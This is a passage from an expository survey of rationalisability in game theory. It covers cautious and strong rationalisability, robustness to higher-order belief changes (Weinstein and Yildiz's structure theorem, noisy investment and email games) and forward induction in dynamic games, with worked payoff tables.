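Pearce's version, cautious rationalisability, does not require anyone to make mistakes. In Hammond's description, we first find the rationalisable strategies, then keep only those that are best responses to a belief that gives every surviving strategy of the opponents positive probability. We then find the rationalisable strategies of the smaller game, and repeat until nothing changes. If players may believe that their opponents' choices are correlated, this is equivalent to removing strictly dominated strategies until none are left, removing all weakly dominated strategies once, and repeating these two steps.

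He illustrates it with a game in which both players always receive the same payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 2 | 2 |
| **Up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary rationalisability eliminates only Down, which Safe strictly dominates. With Down gone, Left is better than Right against Up and equally good against Safe, so a cautious column player rejects Right. The row player then gets 3 from Up and 2 from Safe, so only (Up, Left) remains.

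In 1990 Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg derived a more permissive procedure by assuming that players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. It removes weakly dominated strategies once, at the start, and only strictly dominated ones after that. In this game it eliminates only Down, because Right is not weakly dominated while Down remains. Keeping Right might be reasonable. Suppose the column player is almost certain that the row player will choose Safe. His choice then depends on the small chances of Up and Down. Left gains him 3 if she plays Up, and Right gains him 1 if she plays Down, so he should choose Right if he thinks Down is more than three times as likely as Up. He could think so if he suspects that her payoffs differ slightly from those in the table.

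Caution is hard to combine with certainty that others are rational. Suppose two players get 1 each unless the first chooses D and the second chooses R, in which case both get nothing. D and R are both weakly dominated. But the second player's only reason to avoid R is the chance that the first will choose D, and if she is certain that he is cautious, she gives D no chance. R is then as good as her alternative. By the same argument, D is as good as his, so either might be chosen and both players again have a reason to avoid them. Hammond shows that a procedure that reconsidered rejected strategies in this game would reject and readmit D and R forever. Pearce's procedure avoids this by never readmitting a strategy. The order of removal also matters, because removing either D or R first lets the other survive.

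Epstein points out that, in general, caution requires a player to give every strategy of her opponent some weight, while knowing in Savage's sense that he will not use a strategy requires her to give it none. A theorist who wants both has to change what "knowing" means. One option is to give players a second belief, which they use only to break ties under the first. The player can then assume that D will not be played and still take it into account when two choices are otherwise equal.

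### Is common belief in rationality part of decision theory?

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, raised a more basic doubt. As Isaac Levi summarises their position in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998), under expected utility theory a player should maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs about the others, but no Bayesian norm determines what she should believe. Whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want are all empirical questions.

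On this view, only the first round of elimination follows from decision theory. In the full three-by-three game, that round eliminates only Right. The row player can choose Bottom if she expects Right, which would be a mistake by her opponent. He can choose Centre if he expects Bottom. The six outcomes that ambiguity aversion allowed are therefore all possible again, even though the players now satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

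John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He added that even when they do not expect complete rationality, game theory can help them form reasonable expectations. His reply is a good reason to use such information when players have it, but it does not show that they always do. Bernheim already allows for this by listing common knowledge of rationality as a premise alongside Savage's axioms.

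Kadane and Larkey also thought that, under their approach, whether people play once or repeatedly matters more than in conventional theory, and whether the game is zero-sum or has more than two players matters less. This makes sense if beliefs come from evidence, because repeated play provides it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) describe later work in the same spirit on two Bayesians who take turns to move. The players' best strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium, and neither player has to know the other's best choices.

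### Players who may be seen through

Even the first round depends on the assumption that if one player changed her strategy, the others would carry on as before. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, observe that game theory normally makes this assumption by treating players as opaque. They consider "translucent" players, who may believe that a change of mind would show, perhaps in their face or voice, and that others would react.

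In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, so rationalisability and equilibrium both predict that both players defect. *Translucent Players* (2016) describes a player who believes that her opponent would, with probability α, detect a switch in her strategy and change his own in response. Suppose she intends to cooperate, thinks he will cooperate with probability β, and expects him to defect if he detects a switch.

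Her expected payoff from cooperating is 3β. If she switches to defecting, she gets 4 if he was going to cooperate and does not notice, and 1 otherwise, so her expected payoff is 1 + 3β(1 − α). Cooperating is at least as good if αβ ≥ ⅓. If she is certain that he means to cooperate, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability 0.8, the chance of detection has to be at least about 42%. If β is below ⅓, defecting is better whatever the chance of detection.

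A player can still maximise her expected payoff when her probabilities for her opponent's choice depend on her own choice. Savage's framework excludes this dependence, because an act in it has no effect on which state of the world is true. Allowing it makes dominance exclude far fewer strategies. If any reaction is conceivable, we can exclude only strategies whose best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff from some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is not excluded, because its best payoff is 3 and the worst payoff from defection is 1.

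Halpern and Pass also adapt common belief in rationality. In their version, each player believes that the others are rational and would remain so even if she switched strategies, believes that the others believe the same, and so on. Halpern and Pass characterise the strategies consistent with this condition.

One objection is that if the opponent can see a switch and react, the players are not choosing simultaneously and the table describes the wrong game. Bernheim made this objection about communication. But a player may wrongly believe that her opponent can see her switch, and a larger game in which he does observe her would misdescribe that case. Frahm (2015), in *Rationality and Best Response*, goes much further and denies that players can ever take the others' strategies as fixed when comparing their own. Translucency is easier to defend because it lets that depend on each player's beliefs,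 and people often have good reason to think that nobody can see them choose.

### What the foundation supports

Rationalisability is grounded in decision theory in the sense that we can derive it from a theory of individual choice without assuming that players predict each other's choices correctly. Epstein's theorem strengthens this result, since the derivation works for many such theories. But decision theory does not establish which of these theories real players follow, whether they expect each other to follow it, or whether their choices are hidden, because these depend on the particular people and situation.

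How much this matters depends on the game. In the Cournot duopoly, for each output that the procedure removes, some other output always earns more against the rival's remaining outputs, so the prediction holds for any players who prefer more profit to less and commonly believe this of each other. The same is true of games of strategic complements with one pure equilibrium. The prediction of (Top, Left) in the three-by-three game is more fragile because it depends on a mixture to eliminate Bottom. An analyst who knows payoffs only in money should therefore check whether each elimination needs a mixture and, if it does, whether the players could be risk-averse enough to keep the strategy.

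## Do sharper predictions survive small changes in players' beliefs?

In every game so far except the auctions, the payoffs have been common knowledge. Real situations meet that condition only approximately, so it matters whether a prediction still holds when the condition fails slightly. This gives a powerful argument for stopping at rationalisability, because under certain conditions its predictions survive small doubts about the payoffs and any further predictions of a sharper concept do not.

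### Beliefs about beliefs

A player's first-order belief is her probability distribution over the possible payoffs. Her second-order belief is a joint probability distribution over the payoffs and her opponent's first-order belief, her third-order belief adds his second-order belief, and so on. This infinite list is her belief hierarchy. If the payoffs are common knowledge, she is certain of them, certain that her opponent is certain of them, and so on at every level.

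Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, extended the elimination procedure to such players. In each round, an action survives for a player with a given hierarchy if it is a best response to some belief about the payoffs and the others' actions. That belief must fit her hierarchy and give probability only to actions that have survived for opponents with the hierarchies she thinks they have. The resulting concept, interim correlated rationalisability, describes what players can do under common belief in rationality. It is "interim" because each player already has her private information, and "correlated" because she may think the others' actions are linked to each other and to the unknown payoffs.

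Interim correlated rationalisability lets a player believe that her opponent's choice is correlated with a payoff-relevant fact neither of them has observed, which looks odd at first. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed and neither player has seen the result. Player 1 can choose Down, which pays her 0.6, or Up, which pays her 1 if player 2's choice matches the coin (Left for heads, Right for tails) and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets the same payoff whatever happens, so he might choose either. If his choice is independent of the coin, Up pays 1 half the time, so she should choose Down. Interim correlated rationalisability also allows Up, because she may believe that his choice will tend to match the coin.

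Dekel and colleagues defend this with a second version of the game, in which each player privately sees a colour, red or blue. The colours match with probability ⅔ if the coin shows heads and ⅓ if it shows tails, so a player learns nothing about the coin from one colour alone, and the players' belief hierarchies are the same as before. But if player 1 sees red and expects player 2 to choose Left on red and Right on blue, she thinks Up will win with probability ⅔. She can then choose Up even if she treats his choice as independent of the coin given his colour. A concept that required this independence would give different answers for identical hierarchies, depending on whether the analyst included the colours in the model. Dekel and colleagues prove that interim correlated rationalisability depends only on the hierarchy.

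### An investment game with noisy signals

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that a little uncertainty about payoffs can matter a lot. In one example, two players each decide whether to invest.

| | Invest | Don't invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Don't invest** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If a player thinks her opponent will stay out with probability q, her expected payoff from investing is θ − q. When θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both actions are rationalisable. It is an equilibrium for both players to invest, and also for neither to invest.

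Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2, as in Heifetz and Kets's *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (2018). Each player sees a private signal equal to θ plus an error. The two players' errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from −ε to ε. Except near the ends of the range, a player with signal x expects θ to be x on average and thinks her opponent's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers.

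The first round eliminates investing for anyone with a signal below 0, who would expect a loss even if the opponent were sure to invest. A player whose signal is just above 0 then faces a nearly 50% chance that her opponent's signal is below 0 and that he stays out. She expects at most about −½ from investing, so she stays out too.

The same step works at any point below ½. Suppose elimination has shown that nobody with a signal below k invests. A player whose signal is exactly k thinks her opponent's signal is below k with probability ½, so she expects at most k − ½ from investing. If k is less than ½, this is negative, and it is still negative for signals slightly above k, so elimination continues until k reaches ½. Players with signals above 1 must invest, and the same reasoning lowers that boundary to ½. The only rule that survives is to invest if the signal is above ½ and stay out if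 it is below. With ε = 0.1, the boundaries move as follows.

| Round | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 0.814 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 13 | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The outcome may be bad for both players. If θ is 0.4 and the signals are very accurate, both know that they could earn about 0.4 each by investing together, yet neither invests.

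Smaller errors do not restore the second action. If ε is 0.001 and a player's signal is 0.4, she is sure that θ is between 0.399 and 0.401, and sure that her opponent is sure that it is between 0.397 and 0.403. Each further level widens the range by 0.002 on either side. After about 200 levels the range includes negative values of θ, at which investing makes no sense, and elimination works back from there. As ε shrinks, her beliefs at any given level approach those she would hold if θ were common knowledge, but the prediction does not approach the common-knowledge prediction.

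### The answer depends on the kind of doubt

Carlsson and van Damme took this as a reason to select one equilibrium of the original game, the one in which players act as if the opponent's choice were a coin toss. But a different source of uncertainty gives a different answer. In an example that Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published in 2000, the players also see a public forecast, y, and all the errors follow the normal distribution. As the private errors shrink, the forecast becomes more accurate too, but more slowly. Elimination again leaves a single threshold, which in the limit solves

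x = Φ(√π (x − y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If y is ½, the threshold is ½. If y is 1 it is about 0.05, and if y is 0 it is about 0.95.

The forecast matters even though the private signals are far more accurate, because it helps a player guess whether her opponent's signal is higher or lower than her own. With a signal of 0.3 and a forecast of 1, she thinks there is only about an 11% chance that his signal is lower than hers. She therefore invests, but she would stay out if the forecast were ½. So either action can be the only rationalisable one for players who are almost certain that θ is 0.3.

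### The structure theorem

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved that in any finite game, if a model has finitely many possible belief hierarchies, we can make any action that is rationalisable for a player her only rationalisable one. We do this by changing the higher levels of her hierarchy, and we can hold as many of the lower levels as we like almost fixed. The action then remains the only rationalisable one after any further change that is small enough.

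The theorem needs a richness condition, which is that each action is strictly dominant under some possible payoffs. The player herself need hardly believe in such payoffs, as long as they appear somewhere far up her chain of beliefs about beliefs.

A version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game shows how one remote doubt spreads through the players' beliefs about each other. In the investment game, θ is either 2/5 or −2/5, with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 2/5, her computer emails player 2's computer, and the two keep replying automatically until a message is lost, which happens to each message with probability ½. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and received. After ten messages, both players know that θ is 2/5, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels.

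Player 1 stays out if she sees that θ is −2/5. If player 2 has received nothing, he thinks θ is −2/5 with probability ⅔, so he stays out too. If player 1 has sent one message and had no reply, she thinks with probability ⅔ that it never arrived. Investing would then earn her at most 2/5 − 2/3, which is negative. The same odds apply at every later stage, so nobody invests, however many messages get through. But if the alternative to 2/5 is 6/5 instead of −2/5, player 1 is certain to invest when she sees 6/5. At every later stage, each player assigns probability at least ⅔ to the other investing and expects at least 2/5 − 1/3 from investing, so everyone invests.

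The general proof builds a chain of this kind for each rationalisable action. We can do it for a1 in Bernheim's four-by-four game.

1. Imagine a player B who is certain that the payoffs make b1 dominant. He plays b1.
2. An A who believes the payoffs in the table, and is certain she is facing this B, can only play a3.
3. A B who believes the table and is certain he is facing this A can only play b3.
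4. An A who believes the table and is certain she is facing the B in step 3 can only play a1.

The last player believes the table is correct, believes that B believes it, and believes that B believes that she believes it. The doubt first appears at the fourth level, and going round the cycle of best responses again moves it four levels higher. In other games, an action may be a best response only to a belief that spreads probability over several of the opponent's actions. The proof then makes the player unsure which of several opponents she faces, each with only one rationalisable action. If the action only ties with another, the proof breaks the tie by giving a tiny probability to payoffs that make the desired action dominant.

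### Why no refinement is robust

Weinstein and Yildiz call a prediction robust if it stays true in every model that nearly matches the players' beliefs up to some finite level, when the analyst applies the same solution concept to that model. Rationalisability's predictions are robust in this sense because elimination in round k depends only on the first k levels of belief. An action ruled out in round k therefore stays ruled out after a small enough change in those beliefs.

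A refinement that excludes any rationalisable action is not robust to small changes in players' beliefs. By the theorem, there are nearby beliefs under which the excluded action is the only rationalisable one, so the refinement must then select it. This applies to Nash equilibrium and to all the stricter versions of it that always give an answer. In Bernheim's game, the prediction (a2, b2) is therefore not robust, although it is the only equilibrium. Assuming a common prior doesn't make it robust. That assumption singled out (a2, b2) when the payoffs were common knowledge, but Weinstein and Yildiz show that the nearby beliefs under which a1 is the only rationalisable action can also come from a model with a common prior.

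Their results also show that the multiplicity described earlier is, in one sense, a special case. Every hierarchy of beliefs has another arbitrarily close to it with only one rationalisable action, and small enough changes to that second hierarchy leave the action unchanged. A hierarchy has several rationalisable actions only if it lies on a boundary between regions where different actions are uniquely rationalisable, though games with commonly known payoffs often lie on such boundaries. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not make multiplicity improbable, since the result concerns closeness and not probability. The result is also of limited help to an analyst, who knows that a fuller description might yield one answer but cannot tell which.

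### How small is a small change?

In the email game θ is 2/5 only half the time, so before any player learns θ, the game is very different from one in which θ is always 2/5. In 1997 Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris proposed that a model should count as nearby only if it gives the original payoffs a high probability from the start. Under their definition, some equilibria are robust. With θ = 2/5, nearby models can select staying out but not investing.

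An analyst who can put probabilities on the models can also do better. Suppose she gives equal probability to three cases: it is common knowledge that θ is 2/5, the players are in the first email game, or they are in the second. If she learns that player 2 has at least ten levels of knowledge that θ is 2/5, she should be about 99.8% sure that it is common knowledge, because such long exchanges of messages are rare in the email games. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this, but their argument is for situations in which the players simply have beliefs and the modeller has invented the earlier stage at which chance decided everything. An auction house with long records may know the distribution of bidders' values, but two firms facing a new technology probably have no such stage to refer to.

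Their measure of closeness also lets beliefs at the 200th level change completely, provided the lower levels hardly change. They justify it by the limits on what an analyst can observe, and add that players themselves probably have only partly formed beliefs about beliefs. This second reason can also be used against them, because if people have no clear belief at the 200th level, it is hard to see how such a belief could determine what they do.

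Under other measures of closeness, two hierarchies are close only if they lead to similar behaviour, and the noisy investment game is not close to the one with known payoffs. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that an equilibrium survives, at least approximately, if there is common belief in the payoffs with high probability, so that doubts stay small at every level. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that nobody could check this without seeing the whole hierarchy. That is true, but people often have good grounds for assuming it anyway, as when an experimenter reads the payoffs aloud to everyone in the room.

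### Restricting the possible payoffs

The richness condition amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. The investment game shows what can happen without the richness condition.

Suppose it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, though players may be unsure where. Neither action can then be dominant, so no chain can start. Whatever a player believes about θ, she should invest if she is sure her opponent will, and stay out if she is sure he won't. Both actions are therefore rationalisable for everyone, and a refinement that always selects investing is robust, as is one that always selects staying out.

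If θ could instead be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8, staying out might be dominant but investing never could be, so doubts can make staying out the only rationalisable action, but not investing. At θ = 0.4, the sharpest robust prediction is that nobody invests, which rationalisability alone cannot establish.

Chen, Takahashi and Xiong (2022), in *Robust refinement of rationalizability with arbitrary payoff uncertainty*, characterise the robust refinements for any such restriction on payoffs and show exactly when Weinstein and Yildiz's criticism of equilibrium selection remains valid. They find new robust refinements in first-price auctions and Cournot competition, among other cases. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, extends their method to games in which players move in turn and finds that some refinements are robust there too. In Wang's framework,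 the structure theorem holds exactly when, with the player's own information about payoffs held fixed, every action that is rationalisable under some beliefs is the only rationalisable action under others. Investing fails this condition in the example with θ between −0.5 and 0.8.

The choice between rationalisability and a sharper solution concept therefore depends partly on what the analyst is willing to treat as common knowledge. It is easy to defend the assumption that a firm prefers more profit to less, but harder to defend the assumption that no player thinks a project could be worthless, or thinks another player might think so, and so on through every level of beliefs.

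### Doubts about reasoning and rationality

The theorem relaxes common knowledge of payoffs but keeps the idealisations that players have beliefs at every level and that each is sure the others are rational. Its long chains of reasoning need both. In the noisy investment game with ε = 0.001, the boundary moves by at most 0.002 in each round, so ruling out investing for a player with a signal of 0.4 takes more than 200 rounds.

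Heifetz and Kets allow players' reasoning to stop at some finite depth. A player of depth one has a belief about the payoffs but none about her opponent's beliefs, so she treats any action by him as possible. If she expects θ to be between 0 and 1, she can justify either action. A player of depth two can also justify either action if she has a similar belief about θ and is sure she is facing such an opponent, and the same reasoning extends to higher finite depths. A player of unlimited depth can justify either action too if she is sure that her opponent's reasoning stops somewhere. With such players, more than one action can remain rationalisable after any sufficiently small change in beliefs.

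The result applies even when players are almost certain that the others reason without limit. Heifetz and Kets construct a version of the noisy game in which everyone reasons without limit, is sure that the others do, and is sure that the others are sure of this, up to some fixed number of levels. As the noise shrinks, the signals at which both actions are rationalisable come to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, just as when θ is common knowledge. They also show that in some models every strict equilibrium (one in which each player has only one best response) is robust. In those models, if θ is known to be 0.4, both players investing and both staying out are robust predictions. Robustness is then no longer an objection to equilibrium, though it doesn't help to choose between equilibria.

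This reversal holds for a class of models, but not for every model with slight doubts about depth. It also relies on a measure of closeness that treats a player who stops reasoning at level ten as clearly different from one who stops at level nine, even if they agree on everything up to level nine. An analyst therefore has to detect that a player's reasoning has stopped, which may be no easier than observing her beliefs at very high levels.

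Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, ask instead how confident players must be in each other's rationality for Weinstein and Yildiz's result to hold. They let that confidence vary across levels of reasoning. The result holds if confidence stays above a certain threshold at every level, but fails if it falls towards zero at high levels.

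The email game suggests why there is a threshold. Suppose each player thinks the other is rational only with probability λ, however many messages he has received, and might otherwise do anything. In the first version, a player can be sure only that her opponent will stay out with probability at least ⅔λ. To rule out investing when θ is 2/5, this must exceed 2/5, so λ must be above 0.6. In the second version, she must be sure that he will invest with probability above 3/5, so λ must be above 0.9. The chain of reasoning therefore survives moderate doubts about rationality as long as they do not grow. But it seems likely that people become less confident at higher levels of reasoning. If so, the structure theorem is a weaker objection to equilibrium than it first seems.

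### Doubts about who sees what

Players may also be unsure whether their choices will stay secret. A firm that sets its output in private may worry about a leak, or suspect that its rival expects one. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) keeps the payoffs common knowledge and varies only players' beliefs about whether one of them will see the other's move before choosing. An earlier version of the paper illustrates the effect with this game, in which Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

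| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every action is rationalisable if the players choose simultaneously and both know it. If Bob could see Ann's move, she would choose U and he would reply with L. Now suppose that neither sees the other's move and both know this, but Bob thinks Ann believes it is common belief that he will see her move. He expects U and plays L. If Ann knows that he thinks this, she plays U, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. At whatever level the doubt occurs, (U, L) is the only rationalisable outcome. A doubt about whether Ann will see Bob's move selects (M, C) instead. Doubts of this kind cannot robustly select D or R, because neither player would choose the (1, 1) outcome if they moved first and the other could see the move.

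A prediction that excludes D and R is therefore robust to doubts about observability, even though it is sharper than rationalisability. If it is common knowledge that Ann moves first, so that only her move could leak, the robust prediction narrows to (U, L). Ann gets the advantage of moving first even if nobody sees her move. Penta and Zuazo-Garin obtain similar results for zero-sum games with a pure equilibrium and for coordination games with one efficient equilibrium. Wang also allows for partial leaks and finds that one robust prediction survives: each player will choose either the action she would take as an observed first mover or her best response to the action the other player would take as an observed first mover.

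These refinements survive only because everyone is sure of the payoffs. If players can also be unsure of the payoffs, and the possible payoffs are rich enough, Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem applies again. Someone far enough up the chain of beliefs may then think D is dominant, which can again make (D, R) the only rationalisable outcome.

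## Can predictions be sharpened without assuming equilibrium?

When players move in turn, each can learn from what the others have already done. Rationalisability can then give much sharper predictions without requiring anyone to predict the others correctly, but only if it takes the order of moves into account. Hammond gives a two-move game in which ordinary rationalisability does not. Player 1 can stop the game, which gives her a payoff of 2 and player 2 nothing, or let player 2 move. He then chooses between a, which gives her 3 and him 2, and d, which gives her 1 and him 3.

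If player 2 gets to move, he should choose d. But ordinary rationalisability compares complete plans, as if the players fixed them in advance. If player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop, his plan makes no difference to his payoff, so a is a best response. Player 1 can then justify letting him move by expecting him to choose a. Every strategy in the game is therefore rationalisable, including a, which player 2 would never carry out.

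We can exclude a by requiring a rational player's strategy to be a best response at every point in the game that she could reach by following it, given what she would believe there. Player 2 must then plan to choose d. If player 1 believes that he is rational in this sense, she expects a payoff of only 1 from letting him move, so she stops.

### What to believe after a surprise

This stronger requirement depends on what players would believe at each stage. A player normally updates her initial belief by Bayes' rule. But if her opponent makes a move to which she gave zero probability, the rule would require dividing by zero, so she needs a new belief. The two main versions of rationalisability for dynamic games differ in which new beliefs they allow.

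In weak rationalisability, players are rational and hold common belief in rationality when the game begins. After an unexpected move, a player may believe anything that fits what she has seen, including that her opponent is irrational.

In strong rationalisability, which Pearce introduced in 1984, a player adopts at each point in the game the strongest hypothesis about the others that the moves so far have not contradicted. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, describes these hypotheses as a hierarchy. The weakest is that the other players might do anything. The next is that they are rational, the next that they are rational and reason in the same way about everyone else, and so on.

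The elimination procedure for strong rationalisability is as follows.

1. Start with all the strategies of all the players.
2. Remove every strategy that is not a best response, at every point it can reach, to any beliefs the player might hold there.
3. Test the remaining strategies again with restricted beliefs. If the opponents' surviving strategies could have led to a given point, a player there must be certain that they are using those strategies. If not, she must go back to the latest round whose survivors could have led there, and be certain of those.
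4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more goes.

Weak rationalisability restricts only the beliefs that players hold at the start and any that follow from them by ordinary updating.

### Battle of the Sexes with an outside option

Suppose Rowena and Colin will play the Battle of the Sexes unless Rowena first chooses to stay out, which gives them 2 each. If she goes in, they choose a place at the same time, and Colin knows only that she has gone in.

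| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Go in, choose A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Go in, choose B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The first round removes Rowena's strategy of going in and choosing B, which gives her at most 1, while staying out gives her 2. Colin's b survives this round because he might expect B. In the second round, he must explain her entry by a strategy that survived the first. The only one is going in and choosing A, so he is certain of A and chooses a. Rowena may still expect b in this round, so staying out survives. In the third round she is certain of a, so she goes in and chooses A for a payoff of 3. Strong rationalisability therefore leaves only entry followed by (A, a).

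Weak rationalisability removes only Rowena's plan to go in and choose B. Colin may be certain at the start that she will stay out. If she then goes in, he may decide that she is irrational, expect B and choose b. Rowena can therefore stay out because she fears that Colin will choose b, or go in hoping that he will choose a and get nothing when he chooses b.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium, the standard refinement of Nash equilibrium for dynamic games, requires equilibrium play in every part of the game that could stand as a game on its own. It allows entry followed by (A, a), but it also allows Rowena to stay out, because (B, b) is an equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes and would give her only 1. Strong rationalisability is sharper here, although it does not assume that anyone's beliefs are correct.

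This could not happen in a game where everyone moves at once, because equilibrium strategies always survive elimination there. The proof of that result fails in dynamic games. The equilibrium in which Rowena stays out depends on Colin expecting her to play B if she goes in, but the first round has already removed the only strategy in which she goes in and plays B.

Colin's reasoning is an example of forward induction, which means inferring what a player will do next by treating their past moves as rational choices. Hammond argues that such reasoning makes more sense without equilibrium. In an equilibrium where Rowena stays out, the players already know how they would play if she went in, so her going in can only be a mistake. But if Colin is unsure what she will do, her giving up 2 to go in is useful evidence, because going in makes sense only if she means to choose A and thinks there is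 at least a ⅔ chance that he will choose a.

### Rationality as a working hypothesis

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, worked out what players must believe for strong rationalisability to follow. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and stays certain until the moves contradict it.

The first round of elimination requires only that the players are rational. The second also requires each player to strongly believe that the others are rational. The third also requires each player to strongly believe that the others meet both of these conditions, and so on. If the model includes every belief that players could hold about each other, the strategies that meet all these conditions are exactly the strongly rationalisable ones.

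Unlike ordinary belief, strong belief in a combination of claims does not require strong belief in each one. At the start, Colin can be certain both that Rowena is rational and that she expects b. Each claim is compatible with her going in, but together they imply that she will stay out. If Colin strongly believed each claim separately, he would have to remain certain of both after she went in, which is impossible. But he can strongly believe the combination, because her entry contradicts it and leaves him free to give up either part. If he gives up her rationality, he can expect B and choose b. The prediction therefore depends on which beliefs players would give up first, as well as on what they believe at the start.

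Battigalli and Siniscalchi want their theorem to help people who use strong rationalisability judge whether its assumptions suit a particular situation. They do not present it as an unqualified defence of the concept.

### The link with backward induction

A game has perfect information if players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Backward induction solves such a game by finding the best last move, then the best move before that, and so on. If no player is indifferent between any two endings, this gives a single outcome. Battigalli proved that strong rationalisability gives the same outcome in all these games, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi used this result to identify beliefs that are sufficient for players to reach that outcome.

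The two predictions can rest on quite different reasoning. In a game that Battigalli and Siniscalchi take from Philip Reny, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at her first move | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at his first move | 1 | 2 |
| Player 1 stops at her second move | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 stops at his second move | 0 | 3 |
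| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, player 2 would stop at his second move. Anticipating this, player 1 would stop one move earlier. Player 2 would therefore stop at his first move, so player 1 stops immediately.

Strong rationalisability also predicts that player 1 stops immediately, but not that player 2 would stop at his first move. If she continues, she gives up 3 and could get at most 2 by stopping later, so continuing is rational only if she hopes to reach the end and get 4. Player 2 would therefore expect her to continue again, so he plans to continue too and collect 3 at his second move. Since player 1 believes he is rational, she has no hope of getting 4, and she stops at once.

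Critics object that a player might gain by pretending to be irrational. Suppose player 1 can take a certain payoff of 2. If she refuses, she secretly chooses left or right, and player 2 wins a prize for guessing which. Left gives her 3 if he guesses wrongly and 1 if he guesses correctly, while right never gives her more than 1. Under strong rationalisability, player 2 must conclude from her refusal that she chose left, so he guesses correctly and she would have done better to take the 2. But if her refusal convinced him that she was irrational, he might guess that she chose right, and she would get 3 by having chosen left.

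Battigalli discusses a game with this structure and replies that the theory is not contradictory. The theory assumes that the players share the hierarchy of hypotheses from the start, so player 1 knows how player 2 would interpret her refusal and cannot hope to fool him. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the shared hierarchy is an extra assumption about how people revise their beliefs that does not follow from their rationality.

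### Conventions and agreements

Players often come to a game with shared customs that affect what they think possible. Battigalli and Friedenberg (2012), in *Forward induction reasoning revisited*, show that such customs can reverse a forward-induction prediction. Their example is a "lady's choice" convention in a game where the man has the outside option. In the version above, where Rowena has it, everyone would equivalently take for granted that Colin goes to his favourite place, b.

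Going in then gives Rowena at most 1, so she stays out if she is rational. If she goes in anyway, Colin cannot believe both that she is rational and that she expects him to follow the convention. He may therefore expect her to play B, and his best response to B is b. Staying out is now consistent with forward induction.

Directed rationalisability allows for such a convention by changing the elimination procedure only to admit just those beliefs that fit it. Battigalli and Friedenberg also characterise what forward induction can lead to across all possible contexts. In the outside-option game, it can lead Rowena either to stay out or to go in and meet Colin at A. Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows the same two outcomes, so an analyst who does not know what conventions the players share gets no sharper prediction from forward induction than from equilibrium in this game.

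In some other games the context makes no difference. For example, if two people play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times, forward induction leads them to defect in every period, as equilibrium also predicts. Battigalli counts this absence of cooperation among the theory's unintuitive results.

An agreement or an announcement can also shape what players expect. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, considers a game in which Ann can try to bribe Bob, a public official. If she offers no bribe, both get 0. If she offers one, Bob can report her, which gives her −2 and him 0, or accept. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, which gives both of them 1, or confess to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3. With no restrictions on beliefs, strong rationalisability predicts that Ann offers the bribe, Bob accepts it and Ann carries out her plan.

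Now suppose that Ann starts out certain that Bob would report her, and that Bob believes both this and that she is rational. If she is rational, she does not offer a bribe. So if she offers one, Bob has to give up at least one of those beliefs.

If he stops believing that Ann is rational, he may fear that she will confess. He should report her if he thinks the chance of a confession is above ¼, so her initial expectation that he would report her was reasonable, and she does better not to offer the bribe. If he instead concludes that she never expected him to report her, he can still believe that she will carry out her plan, so he accepts the bribe. Ann can work this out, so she can no longer expect him to report her.

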